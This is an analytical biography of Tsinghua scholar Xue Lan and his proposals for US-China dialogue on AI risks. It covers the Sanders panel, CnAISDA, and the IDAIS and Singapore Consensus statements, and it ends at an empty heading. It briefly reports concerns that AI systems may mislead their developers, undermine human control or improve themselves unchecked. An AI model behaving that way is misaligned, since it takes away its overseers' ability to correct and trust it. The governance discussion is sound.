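# Xue Lan on US-China Cooperation and Dialogue on AI Risks

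## Who Xue Lan is and how the two countries talk about AI

Xue Lan (薛澜, born 1959) is a Chinese scholar of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He chairs the expert committee that advises China's science ministry on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), and he argues that China and the United States should work together on AI safety even while they compete to build the technology. Most of the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, are American or Chinese. A safety rule that only one of the two countries adopts would not cover a large share of those models, so the few people who can get a hearing in both capitals attract attention. Xue, who trained and taught in the United States, is one of them.

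### Career and advisory posts

Xue earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy from Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, then taught at George Washington University as an assistant professor. He returned to China in 1996 to join Tsinghua, according to Schwarzman College's biography, *薛 澜*. His research there has covered science and technology policy, crisis management and global governance.

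Xue held leadership posts at Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management from 2000 to 2018, according to Schwarzman College. He was associate dean and executive associate dean before serving as dean from 2008 to 2018, according to the school.

In September 2018 Schwarzman Scholars (2018) announced Xue's appointment as dean of Schwarzman College, which runs an international master's programme at Tsinghua. About 80 percent of its students come from outside China. In April 2020 the university approved the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), a new research centre headed by Xue. According to its overview, the institute aims to raise Tsinghua's academic influence and provide "intellectual support for China's active engagement" in global AI governance. English-language pages sometimes call him the institute's dean and sometimes its director, but both titles refer to the same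 post.

He has kept his American ties as an adjunct professor at Carnegie Mellon and a non-resident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He also sits on the academic committee of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Brookings and CISS jointly host a long-running unofficial dialogue on AI and security, so Xue has a formal link to each side.

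He has advised the government on AI since at least November 2017, when the science ministry named him to a 27-member committee on AI strategy. Most of its members were senior scientists and engineers, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has profiled them. In March 2019 the ministry gave Xue a more important post, as chairman of the new National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee. New America's *Translation* (2019) of the committee's first document lists seven members, two of them from the technology companies JD.com and Megvii. Xue described the committee's task as researching policy recommendations and finding areas for international cooperation. That first document set out eight principles for "responsible AI", one of which calls for international dialogue "with full respect for each country's principles and practices". In 2021 the committee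 issued ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times.

English sources translate the committee's name in several ways and describe Xue's role on it differently. In *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*, ChinaTalk contributor Bit Wise (2024) correctly calls him one of the committee's seven members but doesn't mention that he leads it. In *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*, Dou (2020) calls him the committee's director. Fudan University's biography *Xue Lan* (July 2026) still gives him that title.

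His other government role is counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet. Counsellors give advice but do not run ministries. Bit Wise listed him as a counsellor in 2024, as did the University of Hong Kong (HKU) in its programme for a 2026 conference. None of these biographies gives the date of his appointment. Fudan's short biography omits the post, but this is only weak evidence that he no longer holds it.

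### CnAISDA, China's counterpart to an AI safety institute

Since November 2023, several governments have set up AI safety institutes to reduce the risks of AI. The British and American institutes test new models for abilities that could, for example, help someone mount a cyberattack or misuse biology. China's self-described counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), and Xue is one of the people behind it.

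The fullest account of the association is a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. They drew on dozens of interviews and several hundred Chinese media and Communist Party documents, and found that CnAISDA is closer to a coalition than to an agency. It joins eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. As of June 2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. The British institute, by comparison, started with about £50 million a year and grew to more than 100 people. CnAISDA's phone number and address were Tsinghua's, and its website existed only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

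Singer and colleagues conclude that the association's main function is to represent China in conversations with foreign counterparts. Some member institutions test models, but the association does not. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published by AI Frontiers in October 2025, the same researchers still described it as "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system".

Its origins go back to a small group of Chinese scientists who worried about catastrophic risks from AI in the late 2010s. Their concern appeared in policy in 2021, in the norms of Xue's committee. It gained standing in 2023, when prominent Chinese academics signed a one-sentence international statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, and when China took part in the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Britain and the United States announced the first two safety institutes at the summit,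 and some of China's AI experts began to want one too. Several said so on a conference panel in June 2024. A month later, the Communist Party's leadership included an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" among its goals for the next five years, without specifying which risks it meant.

Months of rumour followed. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to be bidding to become China's AI safety institute, and some websites claimed to represent one. Meanwhile, the existing institutes were forming an international network. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, not including China, though some Chinese experts joined individual sessions. CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at a side event that Xue's institute co-hosted at the AI Action Summit in Paris. MIRI's *Promising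 Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) dates the founding to June 2025, but that is four months after the launch.

Singer and colleagues give much of the credit to "policy entrepreneurs", people who use connections inside and outside government to push an idea until officials take it up. They single out Xue, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. In their account, these advisers came across the idea of a safety institute abroad and adapted it to Chinese politics. The network model spared the leadership from choosing among rival institutions and put no new testing requirements on Chinese companies. Singer and colleagues think the advisers are genuinely worried about catastrophic risk. They are less sure about the leadership, and think its support probably has more to do with wanting a seat in global discussions.

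Xue's own part in this is hard to isolate. The Carnegie study lists him among the figures involved in building the association but credits no particular decision to him. MIRI, a Californian research institute that warns of extinction from AI, counts him among the association's leaders. When the association was launched, DigiChina, a Stanford project, found no named director, only ten "experts" with unspecified roles, and took Xue's place on the list of speakers as a hint that he might have a leading role. He was still active in it in July 2026. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) records that he spoke about assessing national AI capability at a CnAISDA workshop in Shanghai that month, to more than 70 people, some of them from the United States.

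That notice also describes CnAISDA as "representing China", but the association's official status is unclear. Fu Ying has said that it has government support. Singer and colleagues could not establish how it is related to the government or which department backed it. DigiChina saw no clear sign that it is a formal government office, although some of its members sit under ministries and the state supervises all of them.

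### A scholar with state ties

The same ambiguity surrounds Xue. *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), a translation with an introduction from Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, calls him "one of China's leading scholars on AI governance". Before a panel on Capitol Hill that April, Fox News (2026) described him and a fellow speaker as "Chinese Ministry of Science-linked officials". The article quoted Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, as saying that Americans should not partner with "foreign adversaries" in discussions about AI.

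Both descriptions are based on the same appointments. "Official" goes too far, since Xue is a professor who advises a ministry and the cabinet but holds executive office in neither. He is still linked to the state. Singer and colleagues explain that academics are among the main channels through which policy ideas reach China's leaders, and that university presidents are generally Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national goals. A Tsinghua dean therefore works under constraints that a Carnegie Mellon professor does not face, and his silence on a sensitive subject does not necessarily mean he has no opinion about it.

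Those ties are also much of the reason to listen to him. Little would follow if a Chinese scholar with no access to government endorsed a form of cooperation, but an endorsement from the chairman of the national committee shows American readers at least that a well-placed adviser considers the idea safe to defend in public. Xue speaks for neither government, though, so his endorsement doesn't mean that Beijing has adopted the idea or is making an offer.

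### Official talks, unofficial talks and export controls

Diplomats distinguish between two kinds of talks. Track I means official talks between governments, such as the meeting on AI that American and Chinese delegations held in Geneva in May 2024. Only officials in Track I talks can commit a state, for example by signing an agreement, opening an emergency channel or promising to report an accident. But they speak under instructions and have to defend every concession at home, and either government can suspend the talks when relations worsen. Even if a round succeeds, each side has to carry out its own promises, and private AI companies are not bound by them until a government imposes the obligations on them.

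Track II means unofficial talks between scholars, former officials and other experts. Participants can try out ideas that a serving diplomat could not raise, work out what each side means by a term, or draft language for governments to borrow. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which Chinese and Western scientists write joint statements, are Track II talks. Participants cannot commit their governments to anything. Their effect depends on whether officials at home read the results, which is why organisers value people with Xue's connections. A meeting is Track I if the participants have authority to speak for their governments, so people employed by the state can still take part in Track II talks. One of CnAISDA's members, a research centre under China's industry ministry, has joined Track II dialogues on the digital economy.

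US export controls complicate both tracks. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips, which companies use in their thousands to train and run large models, and the advanced equipment needed to make such chips. Washington has revised the limits several times since. BAAI, a founding member of CnAISDA, is also on the department's Entity List of foreign organisations that American suppliers need a licence to serve. Bit Wise reported in 2024 that many people saw computing power as the main constraint on Chinese AI because of the controls, although Xue and his fellow panellists at a discussion in Beijing worried more about talent and about weak ties between companies and universities. Computing power was still short in 2026, when *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) described a Chinese industry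 that is "building around compute constraints".

The controls make cooperation harder for both sides. Beijing regards them as an attempt to hold China back, and when the US invites China to work together on AI safety, it is also denying China the hardware. Singer and colleagues report that US policymakers are sceptical of technical cooperation because it might improve Chinese capabilities with both military and civilian uses. This worry is hard to dismiss, because a developer can use a good test of whether a model can break into computer networks to measure progress at building models that do so. Some safety topics carry less of this risk than others, and much of the argument about US-China cooperation is over which ones.

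### Three kinds of evidence

Readers have to piece together Xue's views on US-China cooperation on AI risks from his speeches and interviews, which are the most direct source, from the documents and meetings he has shared with foreign experts, and from the diplomatic record. Some of his remarks reach the public through state media, such as the interview with the Party newspaper People's Daily that Pekingnology translated in 2026. His speeches and interviews show what he is willing to argue in public, but his advice to the State Council stays private.

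Joint statements show what wording Xue and scientists from rival countries could all accept. Because these statements are compromises, readers can't tell from his signature which sentences he fought for and which he merely tolerated. The diplomatic record is better evidence of what the two governments will do, because it shows what they committed to and how long they went between meetings. But it is weak evidence of Xue's influence, since an agreement that resembles one of his proposals may have come from other people.

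## What he has said himself

Xue made his fullest public case for working with the United States in a few short answers to Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont. Sanders held a discussion about the existential risk of AI on Capitol Hill on 29 April 2026 (30 April in Beijing). His guests included Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal. Xue joined by video from Beijing, as did Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a member of the committee that Xue chairs. Congressional staff and progressive activists made up most of the audience, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. The full transcript is in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders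 invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

### Why international efforts fall short

Sanders asked Xue whether countries had come together against the threat from AI as they had against nuclear war and pandemics. Xue said they had tried, but "not enough and not very effective". He listed the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023, a UN scientific panel, a UN dialogue due that July and various regional and bilateral initiatives, and called these efforts fragmented. He gave three reasons. The risks are so uncertain that people cannot foresee them all. The technology changes faster than the rules, which scholars call the pacing problem. Geopolitics also makes it very hard for the major AI countries to design guardrails together.

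Two months later he explained the pacing problem more fully to the podcast host Kaiser Kuo, in *Agile Governance*. He thinks AI differs from biotechnology and other fast-moving fields because new frontier models now appear within months or even weeks of each other, and because AI affects almost every part of daily life. A regulator who gathers all the evidence, consults experts and follows due process will finish with rules for a technology that has already changed.

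He had given a longer list of obstacles at the China Development Forum in 2024, according to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. He said that companies often don't know what worries regulators, and regulators often don't know what the companies' products can do. Misusing AI is cheap, while preventing misuse is expensive. No organisation ranks above all the others, so Beijing can regulate Chinese companies but not American ones, and the UN may not be able to manage companies at all. This last point explains the fragmentation better than anything he told Sanders, because it would still hold if Washington and Beijing were on good terms.

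Asked what China was doing, Xue described "agile" governance. Officials issue rules quickly, accepting that they will have gaps, and fix them later. They work with companies to find risks instead of playing "cat and mouse" with them, and they avoid heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public. China began with general principles, then passed laws on data and cybersecurity, then wrote narrower rules for products such as generative AI. Xue conceded that the system "still has weaknesses and problems". Agile governance is a reasonable way for one country to deal with slow rulemaking and uncertain risks, but it depends on a government that can call companies in and change their obligations at short notice, and no authority has that power over both American and Chinese developers.

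### Three proposals

Later in the discussion Sanders asked what history teaches about countries facing an existential crisis together. Zeng answered first, and Xue then added three proposals.

He began by disputing what he called the "inaccurate narrative" that the United States and China are in an AI race. Many leading companies now come from those two countries, he said, but disruptive innovation has overturned the order in other industries and could do so in AI. He said the real race is a global one to build the best model that is also safe and reliable. It made sense to start there because the narrative is so common. Krueger told the same panel that "what about China?" is one of the two most common replies he hears when he argues for slowing down, and Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* describes the race as the dominant frame in both American parties.

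The point about newcomers is plausible, but it doesn't help his case much. A race is dangerous when developers cut corners on safety for fear that a rival will get there first, and a third or fourth serious competitor would add to that fear. His other point is more useful, because a company gives up nothing by being careful if developers compete to be safe and reliable. But that is the race Xue would like to see, and he offered no evidence that customers or governments now prefer the safest model to the most capable one.

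His second proposal was for the two countries to find "safe zones", areas where both have an interest in working together despite their rivalry. AI safety is one, he said, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". American, Chinese and other scientists could develop standards, technology and protocols together. If a dangerous system built in one country can harm people in the other, each government has a selfish reason to want the other's developers to be careful, even if the rivalry does not ease.

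Tegmark made a similar argument using the Cold War. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not trust each other, he said, but each knew that a nuclear attack would be suicidal and knew that the other knew it. The comparison is better at explaining why the two sides should talk than why either would keep a promise. Both governments may want to avoid a disaster while each hopes that the other will take the precautions, and Xue did not say how one side would check on the other. He also did not say which safety work belongs inside the zones, though a common form for reporting accidents would reveal far less than a shared test of hacking ability.

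Finally, Xue proposed that the two countries help the rest of the world build its own capacity to narrow the AI divide. He called it "frightening" to imagine a few countries and companies holding the most powerful tool while everyone else has nothing. He said closing the gap would serve the United States and China as well as developing countries, but did not explain how.

Xue does not mention extinction in any of these remarks. Sanders asked the other three panellists whether experts exaggerate the danger that AI will wipe out humanity, and all three said no. Sanders did not ask Xue, who did not mention loss of control that evening.

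### What his institute published afterwards

The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), the Tsinghua institute that Xue heads, published two accounts of the panel. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) is a news report dated 6 May. *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), published a week later, sets out Sanders's questions and Xue's answers under the label "transcript". Both accounts are more specific than Xue was on the night.

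| | Event transcript (Pekingnology) | News report, 6 May (Institute for AI International Governance) | Questions and answers, 13 May (Institute for AI International Governance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work to share | Standards, technology, protocols | Safety technologies, mutual recognition of standards, interoperability protocols, shared risk monitoring | Safety standards, safety technologies, protocols for emergencies |
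| The phrase "safe zones" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who might compete with US and Chinese companies | No one named, but innovation could change the landscape | Not mentioned | Companies from other countries, years later |
| Question about the "elephant in the room" | No | No | Yes |

Xue used the word "protocols" without explaining it, and the additions change what it means. The news report has "interoperability protocols", which are technical rules that let different systems work together. The question-and-answer text has "protocols for emergencies", which would presumably settle what each side does when an AI system causes a serious accident. An engineer could draft interoperability protocols, but emergency protocols need governments. Mutual recognition of standards is also a bigger step than writing standards together, since each country would have to accept products or tests that meet the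 other's rules.

The 13 May text is tidier than his speech and includes a question that Sanders did not ask, so it may come from notes that Xue or his staff prepared beforehand. It is in the first person and on his own institute's website, which makes it good evidence that he supports emergency protocols. The evidence that he supports mutual recognition and shared monitoring is weaker, because they appear only in the institute's paraphrase. The same news report says all four speakers argued that uncontrollable AI is a plausible outcome, although Xue had said nothing about it. He suggested none of the three measures during the panel in Washington.

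### The "elephant in the room" and export controls

In the one question that appears only in the 13 May text, Sanders reminds Xue that he once called geopolitical rivalry "the big elephant in the room" in a lecture. The institute gives no date or place for the lecture, and no recording or text of it has been found. Xue probably did use the phrase, since his own institute printed it without correction, but what else he said about the rivalry there is unknown. In his printed answer, he rejects the race narrative, mentions the rivalry briefly, and moves on to what the two countries have in common.

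He has been blunter in front of Chinese audiences. At a conference on China's digital economy on 1 April 2024, he complained that China's computing power was being "choked" and pointed to the American ban on selling Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China. Geopolitechs called it a rare mention of such problems. Xue blamed domestic weaknesses too, saying that many of China's more than 130 large language models were little more than shells around foreign open-source ones and that Chinese developers also had to cope with poor data and short-sighted investors. He thought the gap between Chinese and American models had widened.

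At the China Development Forum that year, he asked what really counts as a small yard in "small yards, high fences", an American description of the US policy of tightly restricting a narrow set of technologies. He also argued that solving humanity's problems requires more cooperation on AI between China and the United States. He seems to object to how far the restrictions reach. In the remarks that Geopolitechs reported, he did not make lifting them a condition for working together on safety.

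Chinese-language searches turned up no later comment from him on the controls. The subject did not come up on Sanders's panel. In a speech at Tsinghua that Pekingnology translated in 2026, he described Nvidia, Intel, Huawei and Cambricon as competitors in AI chips without mentioning that the US government limits what the American companies can sell in China. He may have changed his mind since 2024, or he may think the subject is unhelpful.

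### The People's Daily interview

At the end of July 2026 the People's Daily published an interview with Xue, which Pekingnology (2026) translated. He divided AI risks into three classes. The first is misuse, including deliberate misuse by criminals. The second is loss of control, which he called "the most concerning one". The third is systemic risk, meaning AI's effects on different parts of society. He said the first two had already begun to appear, while the third was only starting, because society had not yet adopted AI on a truly large scale.

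He was most specific about self-improvement, saying that AI might enter a cycle of improving itself with no further involvement from human engineers, and that nobody could then know how capable it would become. When the interviewer remarked that this would take people out of the loop, Xue replied that it was a stage "that must be avoided". He also said that humanity must keep ultimate control of AI systems and must never hand value judgements over to them. He was more guarded about a pause. He said that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether it was time for one, but when the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, he talked about self-improvement instead. By then he had signed a statement on superintelligence with Tegmark and Zeng.

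Xue spoke more plainly about loss of control to a Party newspaper than he had on Capitol Hill, which is evidence that he does not raise the danger only to impress foreigners. Two weeks earlier, in a Shanghai speech that MIRI quotes, President Xi had warned of loss of control, so the subject was politically safe by July. But Xue had already asked at the April 2024 conference whether artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities, could become uncontrollable and threaten human survival.

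His comment on the United States was gloomier than anything he told Sanders. The interviewer asked whether countries other than China had issued comparable high-level declarations on AI or taken similar action. Xue said that few had, and that there was "little reason to expect more" from the United States "in this area at present", which made China's leadership "all the more important". In context, he was talking about leadership in global governance, and he did not say that talks between the two governments would fail. Still, this was an odd message for an advocate of joint leadership to give Chinese readers while the two governments were reportedly preparing for talks.

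In April Xue argued that newcomers could overturn the US-Chinese lead, while in July he said that "perhaps only China and the United States" had the resources to develop frontier models at present. The two statements are compatible, since the first is about the future and the second about today. The difference also partly reflects the July question, which was whether developing countries would be limited in their ability to lead. Xue acknowledged the two countries' advantage only to argue that developing countries could still innovate by applying AI. His July answer nevertheless weakens his objection to the race narrative, because if only two countries can compete at the frontier now, a race between them is a fair description of the present.

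The audience explains more of the change in how he talks about the AI divide. In Washington he presented closing it as a job for both countries. In the People's Daily he talked about the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a China-initiated body that he said would complement the UN. He said Chinese companies could build AI infrastructure in developing countries, find new customers there and bring useful applications home. He gave the United States no part in this, and American companies would presumably compete for the same contracts.

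He made a similar point in his speech at Tsinghua, saying that countries or companies that combine computing power with good data rules, adaptable organisations and public trust will gain "a genuine advantage in this long-term competition". He called building such a system a strategic foundation for China's move from following technology to shaping it. So he tells Chinese audiences about a competition that China should try to win, but tells Americans that the race narrative is mistaken. This doesn't undermine his case for safe zones, because that case assumes a rivalry, but it makes his attack on the race narrative look more like a message for Washington.

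### Objections to the panel

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked the event before it began. In a post quoted by the news site Domino Theory, he accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI" and compared it to asking Hugo Chávez for economic advice. He added that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports Sanders's reply that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones, and that competition does not rule out cooperation to keep AI safe.

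That addresses the complaint about the guest list but not the argument about standards. Xue's proposal comes closer to answering that argument, because scientists from both countries would write the standards together, so China would not set them alone. Bessent would presumably reject that too. But an American standard protects Americans from a dangerous Chinese model only if Chinese developers follow it, and they have little reason to follow rules they didn't help write.

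The Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous "fantasy" in a headline that Pekingnology reproduces. The board also wrote that Xue and Zeng had "made the case for involving the United Nations to create guardrails". This is a loose account of what Xue said. He mentioned UN bodies among efforts he called fragmented and less effective than they should be, and his safety proposals were for the United States, China and scientists. He made a much stronger case for the UN three months later, when he told the People's Daily that the organization's 193 members give it a legitimacy that other bodies lack.

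Pekingnology quotes a Fox News line that Sanders was "drawing scrutiny for cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials". Xue accepts that the two countries are rivals, and he bases his case for cooperation on shared danger rather than friendship. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks cooperation requires trust. It is less reassuring to someone who fears that China would use the cooperation to catch up, and Xue's vagueness about what belongs in a safe zone weakens his argument here.

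Some investors suspected a plan to slow America down. Stoll reported in the conservative Daily Wire, in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called China's involvement "concerning". Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence company Palantir, said that China was "desperate to use the left" to set the United States back. During the panel, Xue did not ask the United States to slow down. Sanders, the host, has wanted it to for some time, and in September he went further and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Lonsdale's charge therefore fits Sanders's programme better than anything Xue said there, although critics can point to Xue's signature on the superintelligence statement.

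MIRI, which supports cooperation, lists Xue's panel remark about fragmented efforts as one sign that China is willing to coordinate on AI, but in that remark he described a problem without offering to coordinate. MIRI also quotes him as referring to regional and bilateral "agreements", where the transcript has "initiatives", which implies less commitment.

Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which promotes AI safety to conservative audiences. His view falls between the two camps. He told Axios that the US government should talk to China about AI "from a position of strength", because the Chinese Communist Party is an adversary. Xue would surely dispute that the party is an adversary, but someone who believes it is could still accept a safe zone.

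## Joint statements and unofficial dialogues

Xue has joined foreign scientists in making firmer demands than any he is known to have made alone. Between March 2024 and July 2026 he signed, co-wrote or helped to plan six documents on AI safety, most of them about extreme risks, and a colleague has indicated that he backed a seventh. These documents cover some points missing from his short answers to Sanders, such as how one country could check on another.

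### Red lines in Beijing

Four scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. Xue did not sign the statement from their first meeting, near Oxford, but he signed the second, from a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 24 signatories, including Fu Ying, Zeng Yi and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as well as the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance.

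The signatories proposed five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- act to increase its power and influence unduly
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
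- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines

The other four lines depend on the last one, because a regulator can't enforce a limit on a system that hides what it can do. The signatories wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above a set level of computing power or capability. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. A country would keep its access to global markets only if an international audit found that its regulations met a common standard.

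That audit is the boldest idea in the text because outsiders would judge both American and Chinese rules, but the signatories did not say who would carry it out. They were vaguer about access to technology, a subject that divides the two governments. They wanted to stop the spread of the most dangerous technologies "while ensuring broad access to the benefits" of AI, which an American official could read as support for export controls and a Chinese official as an objection to them.

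On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). FAR.AI, whose Safe AI Forum project co-hosted the meeting with BAAI, did not name the officials or report any promise from them.

### The paper in *Science*

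Two months later Xue co-authored a much more detailed programme, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). It warned that unchecked AI development could end in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024, with I-AIIG as Xue's affiliation. His 24 co-authors include Yao, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and David Krueger, who later sat on Sanders's panel.

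They asked technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Developers of frontier AI would have to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their plans keep the risks within acceptable limits, as makers of aircraft and medical devices already do. Until laws were ready, companies would publish "if-then" commitments naming the precautions they would take if a model showed a particular dangerous ability.

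Governments would require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and register key information about frontier systems. They would monitor the use of supercomputers, give outside auditors access from the start of a model's development, and hold developers liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented. For exceptionally capable systems, governments would have to be ready to license or halt development and to require security that could keep out state-backed hackers. The strictest rules would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capability milestones, so people who disagree about how fast AI will advance could still support them.

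Almost all of this is work for national governments. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted national institutions to be able to arrange international agreements, but did not say what the United States and China should agree on.

A week after the paper was published, Xue's school at Tsinghua University publicised his part in it and translated the text into Chinese in *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024).

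### Venice, Shanghai and London

The next IDAIS meeting, in Venice in September 2024, focused mainly on coordination between states. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked states to "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area", separate from their competition over capabilities. Xue signed this statement too, as did Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. The proposal is very close to the "safe zones" that Xue suggested to Sanders nineteen months later. He may have brought the idea to Venice or picked it up there.

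The Venice proposals are more concrete than Xue's remarks on Capitol Hill. National safety authorities would set up incident reporting, contingency plans and tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger an agreed response. States would also work towards mutual recognition of their safety rules. I-AIIG later added emergency protocols and mutual recognition to its accounts of the Sanders panel. Xue had already signed a text containing close versions of both, so the additions look less like embellishments by his staff.

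The signatories also wanted governments and philanthropists to fund research on verification, so that states that mistrust each other could eventually check one another's safety claims, including declarations of large training runs. Independent auditors, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips might all help. Xue's case for safe zones needs verification of this kind, but researchers had yet to develop the methods the signatories described.

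At the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, the signatories warned that some existing AI systems had already shown an ability and a tendency to undermine their developers' control. They called for red lines that an international body would help to verify. IDAIS lists Xue as a signatory. FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* places him at the meeting, but its list of signatories marks him only for Beijing and Venice. That list is probably out of date, since it doesn't mark Hinton for Shanghai either.

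Xue's role, if any, in the fifth meeting, held in London in April 2026, is unknown. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Russell as signatories, but not Xue. The declaration, reprinted in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), is about criminals and terrorists using AI for cyberattacks and biological attacks. Its signatories said that leading AI jurisdictions, "the US and China in particular", have a special responsibility to coordinate against these threats. No IDAIS text calls for US-China cooperation more directly, but this call can't be attributed to Xue without evidence that he signed the declaration.

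### The statement on superintelligence

The most drastic demand linked to Xue is a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that could outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute, whose president is Max Tegmark, released the statement calling for the ban on 22 October 2025. The signatories want it to last until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably. RTHK's *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025) counted Prince Harry and the Trump ally Steve Bannon among the first signatories, and Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* listed Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the Chinese ones.

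The evidence that Xue signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is a remark by Zeng Yi on Sanders's panel. In the transcript that Pekingnology published, Zeng described the statement as "raised by the colleagues here, like Max, Professor Lan Xue, and me". Xue did not correct him, but he did not bring up the statement himself either. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), does not list him among the notable signatories, but that means little because the statement has more than 71,000 signatures. Zeng has worked with Xue for years and had no obvious reason to get this wrong. Xue probably signed, but there is no confirmation from Xue himself.

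Even if he did, he may not want to stop current AI development. Russell, another signatory, said in the press release that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. This understates a text that uses the word "prohibition", though it would fit Xue's reluctance to tell the People's Daily whether a pause could work. The statement also has no enforcement plan, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to observe a prohibition that the other ignores.

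### The Singapore Consensus

Xue played a larger role in planning *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which lists priorities for technical research and leaves out policy. He was one of eight people on the planning committee that prepared the first draft. More than 100 participants from 11 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, then discussed the draft at a conference in April 2025. They contributed as individuals, not as representatives of their employers.

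The Consensus is the best guide to what might belong in one of Xue's safe zones. It describes "areas of mutual interest", where developers would benefit from sharing their work even with competitors, as Boeing and Airbus do on aviation safety. For AI, it suggests some verification methods, standards for managing risk, some risk evaluations, and the thresholds at which a risk calls for action. Thresholds look like the easiest place to start, because two countries could agree on how much hacking ability is too much without handing over the tests they use to measure it.

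A second conference in May 2026 led to an update, with Xue on a steering committee of 14. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) gave more attention to preparing society for accidents and misuse that developers fail to prevent. It also argued that agreeing on priorities and sharing much of the resulting research often helps everyone "at little to no competitive cost". This is plausible for shared reporting of serious cyber incidents, another of its priorities, but less so for the tougher hacking tests it also recommends, which could help attackers too.

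In a brief comment, Xue called the 2025 document "a promising sign that the global community is coming together" (Davies, 2025, *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*). The article also has a highlighted quotation under Xue's name about rival governments not wanting "nuclear blow-ups" in each other's countries, but the body text attributes that remark to Tegmark, so it should not be attributed to Xue.

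### What a signature shows

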